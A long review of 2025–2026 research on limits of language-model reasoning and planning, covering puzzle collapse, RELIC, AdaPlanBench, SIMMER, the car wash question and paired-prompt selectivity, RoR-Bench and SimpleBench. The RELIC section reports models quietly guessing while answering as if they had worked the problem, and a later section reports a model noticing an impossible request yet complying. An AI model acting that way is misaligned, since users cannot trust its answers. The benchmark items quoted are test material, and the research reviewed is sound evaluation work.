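*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections. One was that models run out of output tokens, or expect to. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and listing them for 13 would exceed the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". But the collapse came at eight or nine disks, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stopped sooner than they had to. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move at move 40.

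The second objection was right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing these puzzles. They have since dropped them, but reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen's third objection concerned the form of the answer. When he asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They also repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, in case a badly sampled token had caused the errors in the long lists, but the collapse remained.

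The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. The models could state the method, and giving it to them didn't help, so their difficulty, at least in the Tower of Hanoi, was in carrying out the plan rather than finding it. Sinha and colleagues read the results this way too, and object to calling such failures an inability to reason. *LEAD (2026)* describes a way to distinguish choosing a wrong move from recording a position wrongly. The model receives the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and writes the new position after every move.

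Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested two of the objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits were not the only cause.

The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes 197 crossings, but they repeat an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

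### Do newer models still collapse?

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He gave no data, but suggested it would be interesting to revisit the results.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive rerun so far, but it appeared three months earlier and did not test those models. It gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six eventually failed on most of the puzzles, but at different levels. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level four. GPT-5 Pro was the best at logic formulas, solving them up to level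 six, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube.

Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and to drop abruptly if it relies on rules of thumb. However, their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts an abrupt drop even if accuracy per move stays constant, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. They also count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete or the validator can't read it, so output limits could still explain some of the collapses.

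On *Pencil Puzzle Bench (2026)*, a set of logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as it did with no reasoning. But at the highest setting, 35% of requests timed out or returned an error before the model answered. Counting these as wrong answers would underestimate how many puzzles the model could solve, though a user would still be left without an answer.

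Bubeck's claim is plausible. GPT-5 had already written valid formal plans of several hundred steps, and GPT-6 Astra has since completed long games that no one had explained to it. But neither result tests whether a model still reduces its effort when a puzzle gets too large. A direct test would take little work because the puzzles and their simulators are easy to build. It should report unfinished answers separately from illegal moves.

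### Quiet quitting on a yes-or-no question

Falling effort also appears in a test that needs almost no output. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar can produce the string. Here is a small grammar of this kind:

```
S -> A B        C -> t43
A -> C D        D -> t51
B -> E F        E -> t66
                F -> t72
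```

The rules expand S to C D E F and then to *t43 t51 t66 t72*, so the answer for that string is yes. The answer for *t51 t43 t66 t72* is no, because no rule lets the first two symbols swap places. In the actual test, grammars had up to about 500 branching rules and strings had up to 50 symbols. A program generated them at random, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen them in training.

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to nearly 50% on large ones, about the same as guessing. The reasoning models also wrote less as the problems became harder. Where their reasoning was visible, they switched from working through the rules to judging whether the string looked plausible. The researchers call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only "yes" or "no" can't tell that the model has guessed.

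Models can't fairly be expected to answer correctly every time, because in theory the reasoning must grow in proportion to the size of the grammar and at least with the 1.7th power of the string's length. Ignoring constant factors, a grammar of 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols would require nearly 400,000 steps, more than most models can write in one answer. Giving up may then be sensible, but it is misleading for a model to answer as if it had done the work.

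The paper came out in July 2026, but the researchers ran OpenAI's models, including o3 and o4-mini, in April and May 2025. Its results, like Apple's, are therefore about that generation of models. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) controlled what their models had practiced by studying them in an artificial world where the task was to find the shortest path on a map. This let them vary the map and the route length separately.

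The models transferred well to maps they had never seen, but consistently failed on routes longer than those they had learned from. This is surprising because a long shortest path is made up of shorter ones, which the models were good at finding. For example, if the shortest route from Leeds to Dover goes through London, the part from Leeds to London must be the shortest route between those two cities.

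Tong and colleagues attribute the failure to "recursive instability", meaning that the model becomes less reliable as it repeatedly applies the same skill, each time building on its previous result. The range of examples in the training data limited what the models could do. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not raise that limit. Extra computation during answering improved scores but did not fix the failures on long routes.

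The result shows why the word "transfer" needs care. A new map and a longer route are both unfamiliar problems, but success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. A model trained in an artificial world has had much less varied practice than a commercial one, so the study is better evidence of how such a failure can arise than of whether a current model will show it.

### Constraints that appear when a plan breaks them

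In all of these puzzles, the model knows the rules from the start. People who plan something at home usually discover some of the rules along the way, for example when a tool is missing or someone objects. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 307 household tasks to test whether models can adapt to such discoveries.

Each task comes with a hidden list of world constraints, which limit the tools available, and user constraints, which concern what the person wants. At the middle level of difficulty there are on average about 20 of each. Suppose the task is to remove the wrinkles from a suit:

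1. The model suggests ironing the suit.
2. Language models acting as judges compare the plan with the hidden list. It breaks two constraints: there is no iron at home, and the user worries about tools that produce high heat.
3. A simulated user tells the model about these two constraints and no others.
4. The model proposes a new plan, such as hanging the suit in a steamy bathroom, and the judges check it against the whole list again.

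The exchange ends when a plan satisfies every constraint or the model runs out of turns. It also ends if the model breaks no new constraint for two turns in a row but still has no valid plan, since it must then be repeating earlier violations. Three judges also rate each plan from 1 to 5 on whether the tools are available, whether the plan is physically plausible, whether it would work and whether it is safe. A plan passes only if it averages at least 4 on all four criteria.

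| Model | Final plan met all constraints | Final plan also passed the quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the right-hand column, where even the best model fails on a third of the tasks. But the left-hand column suggests that the models could usually take new constraints into account and had more trouble finding a good plan once the obvious tools were gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints more often than GPT-5 did, but most of its plans then failed the quality ratings. The models' plans also became less effective and less physically plausible as constraints accumulated.

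The models also forgot what the user had said, though this was a smaller problem. The ten models tested averaged 0.5 repeated violations of known user constraints and 0.3 of known world constraints per task. About 18% of tasks ended early because the model kept breaking known constraints.

### Plans that run without error and still spoil the goal

AdaPlanBench reports every violation, but mistakes in a real kitchen can go unnoticed when they happen. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests for such mistakes in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. As in PDDL, each action has preconditions and effects. The simulator also tracks changes that don't block any later action, such as bacteria spreading from raw meat to a surface and then to other food, and checks for this damage after the last step.

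One of GPT-5.4's plans was to pick up raw bacon, cook it, and later pick up the bread without washing hands first. Each step was possible, so an ordinary validator would have accepted the plan, but the bread was contaminated and no later step could undo that.

Lu and colleagues call such mistakes latent failures, as opposed to immediate failures, where a step can't be carried out. They asked six models for complete plans for 100 cooking tasks. They then changed the prompt to have the model predict each action's effects, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. The table gives the percentage of plans with each kind of failure before and after this change.

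| Model | Any failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 → 46 | 74 → 38 | 56 → 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 → 76 | 66 → 75 | 32 → 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 → 48 | 85 → 35 | 29 → 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 → 74 | 96 → 62 | 48 → 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99 | 52 → 43 |

With the ordinary prompt, only 17% of the plans from the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, were free of errors. That figure is a poor measure of latent failures, because most of the faulty plans contained a step that the simulator rejected. Many of these rejections came from the rule that the cook can hold only one object at a time, so picking up an egg while holding a bowl counts as an error. Latent failures affected between 29% and 56% of plans. Some of these also depend on a strict standard, such as requiring the cook to wash dirty eggshells before cracking them, which many cooks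 don't do.

The improvement with the new prompt suggests that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already had much of the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The researchers also tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Asking it only to keep track of objects cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged at about 1.1. Asking it only to check for hazards halved the latent failures, but that instruction also hints that there may be a hazard to find.

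Letting the model act step by step and see the result of each action did not reduce hidden damage. With ReAct, a common method of this kind, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The model got feedback only when a step was impossible, so nothing prompted it to wash its hands, and the extra actions it took to correct other mistakes gave it more chances to contaminate something.

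## Paired prompts: does the answer change when the hidden constraint does?

A model can get even a one-step plan wrong by overlooking an unstated fact. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread quickly, and several groups have since built tests around it.

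### One question, 53 models and 10,000 people

Opper, which sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 models the question. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 chose "drive" on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose it at least once, and 33 never did. GPT-5 got it right seven times out of ten, but the later GPT-5.2 never did.

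The reasons given for the wrong answers were nearly always that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking "will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". In Opper's published records, the choice comes before the reason. If the models wrote their responses in that order, those without a chain of thought had chosen an answer before writing anything about the car.

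Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said "drive". Seven models did better. But the people were choosing between two buttons and had no reason to take much care, so the survey is probably weak evidence of how many drivers with a dirty car would actually walk.

### Is the question unclear?

Some people blamed the question rather than the models. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't specify where the car is, and hardly anyone who wants to wash a car needs to ask how to get to a car wash, so a listener might look for some other meaning. For one user, GPT-5.2's answer was to walk, even at high reasoning effort, but it changed to driving once the question specified that the car was at home.

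That excuse works for some answers but not most. If the car were already at the car wash, the user couldn't drive it there, and the choice would make no sense. The usual wrong answer also just compares two ways for a person to cover 50 meters, without mentioning where the car is.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thought the failures came mostly from smaller models or from models with their reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.5's results give this some support. It never chose "drive" in Opper's ten runs at default settings, but it did choose "drive" for the user who had tried GPT-5.2, with reasoning at medium effort. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said the example no longer works because models have learned it from the internet. Yet in a later poll of 35 models, Opper got 22 answers of "walk" and 12 of "drive".

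New versions of the question are a better check, since a model can't have memorized them. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models about returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and about getting a boat to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore. The models averaged 40% on five such questions. On all 100 of the benchmark's brainteasers, extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by only three points, to 80.3%. Some of the expected answers are debatable, such as sailing the boat to the dock, since a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail.

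### A model can say "drive" by habit

A right answer to such a question is ambiguous too. Perplexity's Sonar models first answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument every time but concluded "walk". A model could also have a general habit of choosing the more cautious or laborious option. It would then get the car wash question right, and any other question where a hidden constraint rules out the easy option, even if the constraint had no effect on its answer.

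To tell a habit from reasoning, the researcher removes the constraint and asks again. A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ only in the one fact that should change the answer, for example:

- *I'm collecting a sofa from a shop 200 meters away. Should I walk or take the van?* (van)
- *I'm collecting a cushion from a shop 200 meters away. Should I walk or take the van?* (walk)

A team at Carnegie Mellon University turned this idea into a score. Let pA be how often a model chooses the action that the constraint calls for (here, taking the van) when the constraint applies, and pR how often it chooses that same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

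S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

(pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1. Its accuracy on questions with a constraint is 100%, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers "walk", or picks between the two at random, has the same selectivity and balanced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had pA = 1.00 and pR = 0.18 on the team's final set of pairs, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 91%.

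Selectivity drops when a model over-activates or under-activates a constraint. Over-activation (rate pR) means acting on a constraint that isn't there, such as choosing the van to carry a cushion. Under-activation (rate 1 − pA) means ignoring a constraint that is there. All of Claude Opus 4.6's errors on these pairs were over-activations.

### How far is too far to walk?

The team's first study measured how strongly seven open-weight models leaned toward each answer. Instead of having a model write text, the researchers read off the probability of each answer word and calculated

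s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means that the model assigned "walk" a higher probability than "drive". For a car wash 100 meters away, Qwen3-32B scored about +5.9, which makes "walk" roughly 365 times as probable as "drive". Six of the seven models rated "walk" as more probable in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B rated "drive" as more probable in all six.

The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. A model that takes the constraint into account should prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. The table shows the shortest distance at which each model preferred to drive.

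| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

Every model switched to driving at a shorter distance when the goal was washing the car than when it was getting coffee. But the preference for walking still faded gradually with distance, and the curves for the two goals had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the car-wash goal shifted the curve toward driving by 2.9 on average, which multiplies the odds of driving over walking by about 18. That shift was still far too small to overcome the model's preference for walking at 100 meters.

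Distance does not always outweigh a constraint. When the choice was between a suitable business and a cheaper one that didn't offer the service, five of six models chose the suitable one at every price difference up to $500. When the task was to get a large purchase home, four of the six respected the constraint at every distance. The car wash question seems to be particularly hard, at least for models answering without written reasoning, as all of these did. Results also depend on the test method. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in every phrasing here but chose it only once in Opper's ten runs.

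### HOB: 500 everyday decisions

For the second study, the team wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, points to the wrong answer. It has 142 situations with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites without one. The other prompts mostly vary the strength of the cue or how openly the constraint is hinted at. The constraints are of five kinds:

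- **Presence:** an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- **Capability:** the chosen means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
- **Validity:** a precondition isn't met, as when someone wants to drive on a flat tire.
- **Scope:** the place doesn't offer the service, like tire repair at a gas station.
- **Procedure:** a step or a time window is missing, as when the shop is closed.

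Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On average, they were right 84.2% of the time when the constraint applied and 73.9% of the time when it didn't. For 12 of the 14, the share of prompts answered correctly all ten times was lower without the constraint. The largest drop was for Llama 4 Scout, from 66.9% to 28.4%.

Presence constraints were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 82 to 93% for the other kinds. In 19 situations that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the cue was strong to 84.3% when it was weak, although the right answer stayed the same.

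HOB is weak evidence of over-activation, however, because its rewrites change too much. In one pair, the first version has the user getting a car washed before a road trip, and the second has the user picking up a gift card from the car wash. The two versions also differed in length by about ten words on average. Another weakness is that a language model graded the answers, and human graders agreed with it less often on the rewrites than on the other prompts.

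### CORE-100: pairs that people checked

The third study used CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs that the team built to correct these faults. The two versions of each situation could differ in only one fact and by at most two words in length. Five people answered each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four of the five chose the action the constraint called for in one version and at least four chose the alternative in the other. Nobody saw both versions of a situation in the same round of ratings. Two more people compared the versions side by side, and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

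Of 141 candidates, 24 failed these checks or proved unsuitable, and the team dropped another 17 once it had its 100 pairs. Some candidates had arguable answers, since many jewelers do replace watch batteries and household bleach can be used in a pool. HOB's own question about washing the car before a road trip failed even after a rewrite. This lends some support to people who found the original question odd, though it doesn't show which of the two versions caused the failure.

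Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026, choosing between two options whose order varied across situations. The table ranks the models by balanced accuracy, and the last column gives their rank by pA alone.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank on pA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 93.8% | 2 (tie) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 92.2% | 5 |
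| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 91.3% | 2 (tie) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 90.8% | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 89.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 85.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 82.6% | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 81.9% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 80.5% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 70.5% | 10 |

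Every model's balanced accuracy is 4 to 11 points lower than its accuracy on the constrained questions alone. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth, and DeepSeek-R1 rises from fifth to second. The top five are only four points apart, so their exact order means little, but GPT-5.4's drop is more meaningful. In 29 pairs, it usually chose the action the constraint calls for in both versions, and in eight it missed the constraint.

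Over-activation was about equally common for all five kinds of constraint, at 19 to 28%, but under-activation was mostly confined to presence. Models respected the presence constraint 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for each of the others. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on presence and 100% on the other four. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right.

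Stating the constraint in the prompt mostly solved the problem for models that had missed it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% when the researchers added a clause naming the constraint. It stayed at about 80% when they added an irrelevant clause of similar length, so the model could evidently use the constraint once it was stated.

The gap between the models and people is uncertain. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87 over all the pairs they saw, including those the team later repaired or dropped, which is about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In the first round, the raters chose the action that the constraint would require in 14% of the versions without a constraint, so either people do this too or some of those first drafts were unclear. High human agreement on the final pairs is guaranteed because the team used the same raters' answers to decide which pairs to keep.

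Selectivity also weights both errors equally, although one is often worse than the other. Taking the van to fetch a cushion is unnecessary but still gets the cushion home, whereas walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. A forced choice doesn't record this difference, or any advice a model would have added in a free answer, such as "walk, unless you have more to carry". The measured over-activation is therefore good evidence that models don't track the constraint precisely, but not that a fifth of their everyday advice is bad.

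### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Many people have tried to fix the car wash failure by changing the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, "drive", in 100 out of 100 trials when the prompt told it to reason in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a working product, it said "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. None of these trials included a version in which walking was right, so even the perfect score could mean only that the instructions made the model favor driving in general.

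The Carnegie Mellon team tested four models on both versions of the CORE-100 pairs, using three common instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. The only improvement that remained significant after correction for the number of tests was a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek-R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. Selectivity fell in six of the 12 comparisons.

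Instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions left its accuracy on the constrained questions almost unchanged, even though it had been getting about half of the presence questions wrong. The instruction also raised over-activation by five points, which a test using only constrained questions would have missed.

A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most important object or place in the prompt was missing. Although this nearly reveals the constraint, it made DeepSeek-R1 much worse. Over-activation rose by 31 points and selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, while accuracy on the constrained questions barely changed.

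On HOB, listing conditions raised the share of all 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right every time from 51.2% to 57.8%. The gain came from prompts without a constraint, while the share on prompts with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, by 10.6 and 12.1 points, but CORE-100 did not confirm this improvement. The two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and grading, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

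### Graders that know the constraint

Grading is a likely cause. Researchers often have a language model grade free-text answers and tell it what each question tests. To see how this affects grades on paired questions, the Carnegie Mellon team had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that a simple program had already graded. When the team gave GPT-5.4 only the question, the correct answer and the response to be graded, its grades matched the program's in all 480 cases.

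For the other set, the grader also saw a description of the pair's constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when the version it was grading had no such constraint. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions without the constraint as wrong, though it graded all 360 answers to the other versions correctly. By these grades, the models would have over-activated in 119 of 120 cases, when they had done so in 24.

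This casts doubt on an earlier result from three members of the same team, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. In May 2026, they tested 14 models on a previous set of pairs, with Qwen3-32B as the only grader. They measured bias as accuracy with the constraint minus accuracy without it. Asking models to think step by step raised this bias by 0.48 on average. Turning on reasoning mode raised it from 0.28 to 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.09 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-R1.

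DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought with or without a reasoning mode, so turning one on shouldn't have changed its answers that much. On CORE-100, where a program read the choices directly, asking for step-by-step thinking changed over-activation by at most about one point. The claim that reasoning makes models apply constraints everywhere probably results largely from the grading, although the pairs also differed.

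The other half of the paper examined the models' internal activations and did not depend on a grader. A simple classifier could predict from these activations whether the constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run on the prompt that left it unstated. This moved the log-odds toward the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B but had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

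Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent the constraint but don't use it. The classifier's results are weak evidence, because the two versions contain different words and the classifier may have learned to recognize those words. The copying experiment is better evidence, though it worked in only one of the two models.

### Newer models and impossible requests

All of the paired results are from July 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra came out. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test without pairs that included two models newer than most of those in the CORE-100 table, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The test used 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't go along with the request. Claude Opus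 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests and selected versions that a strong reasoning model had failed. They suggest that noticing a problem is only part of the difficulty. On 44% of the requests, GLM-5.1 recognized that something was wrong and went along anyway. The paper puts this model's compliance rate after noticing a problem at 86%, but that excludes responses in which it noticed and refused. Including them lowers the rate to about 60%.

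Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised scores substantially. But every request in the set is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. A paired test would include a matching request that is feasible, such as carrying the water with a ladle, and check that the model helps without objecting.

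## Altered cases and supplied information that overrule the usual answer

To make an altered case, a researcher takes a well-known problem and changes one condition so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, leaving the rest of the wording alone. The prompt states the decisive fact, so the model only has to read the problem as written. In the car wash question, the model had to infer that the car needed to be there. An altered case keeps almost the same wording but requires a different method, which is the reverse of the rewritten word problems.

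### Two cars that never meet

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, begin with a standard school puzzle. Two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70. The gap shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes.

In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The gap is 430 km after one hour and 560 km after two. A model that recognizes the puzzle and does the usual division will still answer 2 hours and 18 minutes.

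The puzzle is in Chinese, and the alteration replaces a single character. The English translation is less clear because it has the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of two cars driving toward each other. OpenAI's o1 failed the English version too, but a careful English reader might have given the same answer.

Yan and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, built RoR-Bench, a set of 158 such pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of picture problems. Seventeen people collected brain teasers and children's puzzles from the internet and altered them. Each altered problem had to look much like the original but need a completely different solution, and had to have only one reasonable answer. Models answered each problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the text problems, with and without an added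 instruction to follow the literal wording.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

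Scores fell by an average of 52 points across all the models, far more than new names and numbers had lowered them on GSM8K. Scores on the original puzzles were high partly because Yan and colleagues picked ones that leading models could already solve. That selection doesn't explain why the models failed about three quarters of the altered puzzles, which are no harder than primary-school work.

Reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on the altered problems with its reasoning mode on than with it off, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4.5, which has no trained chain of thought. These early reasoning models could have checked the conditions as they reasoned, but they mostly overrode them.

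### Typos and impossible problems

A model may have taken the altered condition for a typing error, just as someone given the two-car puzzle by a friend might assume the friend meant the usual version. To test this, Yan and colleagues added the instruction in the table, which guarantees that the problems are correct and tells the model to follow their literal meaning. It raised o1's score on the altered problems by 11 points and DeepSeek-R1's by less than four. Some of the errors therefore probably came from trying to correct a supposed typo, but most did not.

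The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Some models became so strict that, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of "fair" and refused to give a definite answer. This resembles the over-activation in the paired prompts, and it shows up only in the scores on the original problems.

Examples helped somewhat. Scores rose by about 10 points on average when the prompt contained five other altered problems with their solutions, and by about 12.5 points when it contained the original version of the same problem, its solution and the instruction to read literally. With the second prompt, o1 did best but solved only 49.4% of the altered problems.

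Thirty-two of the text problems have no solution, such as one about the smoke from an electric locomotive. No model got more than 15% of these right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 3.1%. With the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's only reached 11.3%. GPT-4.5 could evidently identify many unsolvable problems once the prompt raised the possibility.

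The picture problems give a better idea of how the errors arise. Many of the originals show famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the original questions and 17.9% on the altered ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less, from 63.2% to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that OpenAI's models were much more likely to name the illusion. Recognizing it gave those models the right answer to the original question but apparently kept them from looking closely at the altered one.

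Nobody seems to have published a rerun of RoR-Bench on 2026 models. The existing scores are from early 2025, and because other results from that period have gone out of date quickly, these scores are poor evidence about current systems.

### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench, a test with a similar purpose, has more recent scores. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, covering space, time, social cues and trick questions. A question in this style might describe a child who drops three sugar cubes a minute into a cup of hot tea for three minutes, and ask how many cubes are in the cup half an hour later. Multiplying gives nine, but the cubes have dissolved by then.

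On SimpleBench, o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, according to SimpleBench's leaderboard at the time. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark results, listed Claude Fable in first place in June 2026 with 81.9%. A copy of the leaderboard from September 8 in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) shows two models above the human baseline of 83.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. SimpleBench has since struck out the statement on its page that people outperform every tested model.

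The baseline comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Chance alone could move a score based on those 225 answers by about five points in either direction. If other people had taken the test, the baseline could easily have been 79% or 88%, and probably further off, since people differ in ability. Claude Fable's two-point deficit in June and Fable 5.1's three-point lead in September therefore both meant little. The best models now seem to do about as well as those nine people did.

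The prompt also gives the models some help that an ordinary user would not, because it describes them as experts at reasoning who "always pick the most realistic answer". Still, the rise from 41.7% to 86.6% in about two years is far too large for the prompt's wording to explain, so current models would probably also do much better on RoR-Bench.

### Altered medical questions

Medicine has many textbook cases, but the textbook answer can harm a patient who differs from them in one respect. Researchers have altered medical questions in several ways to test whether models detect such differences.

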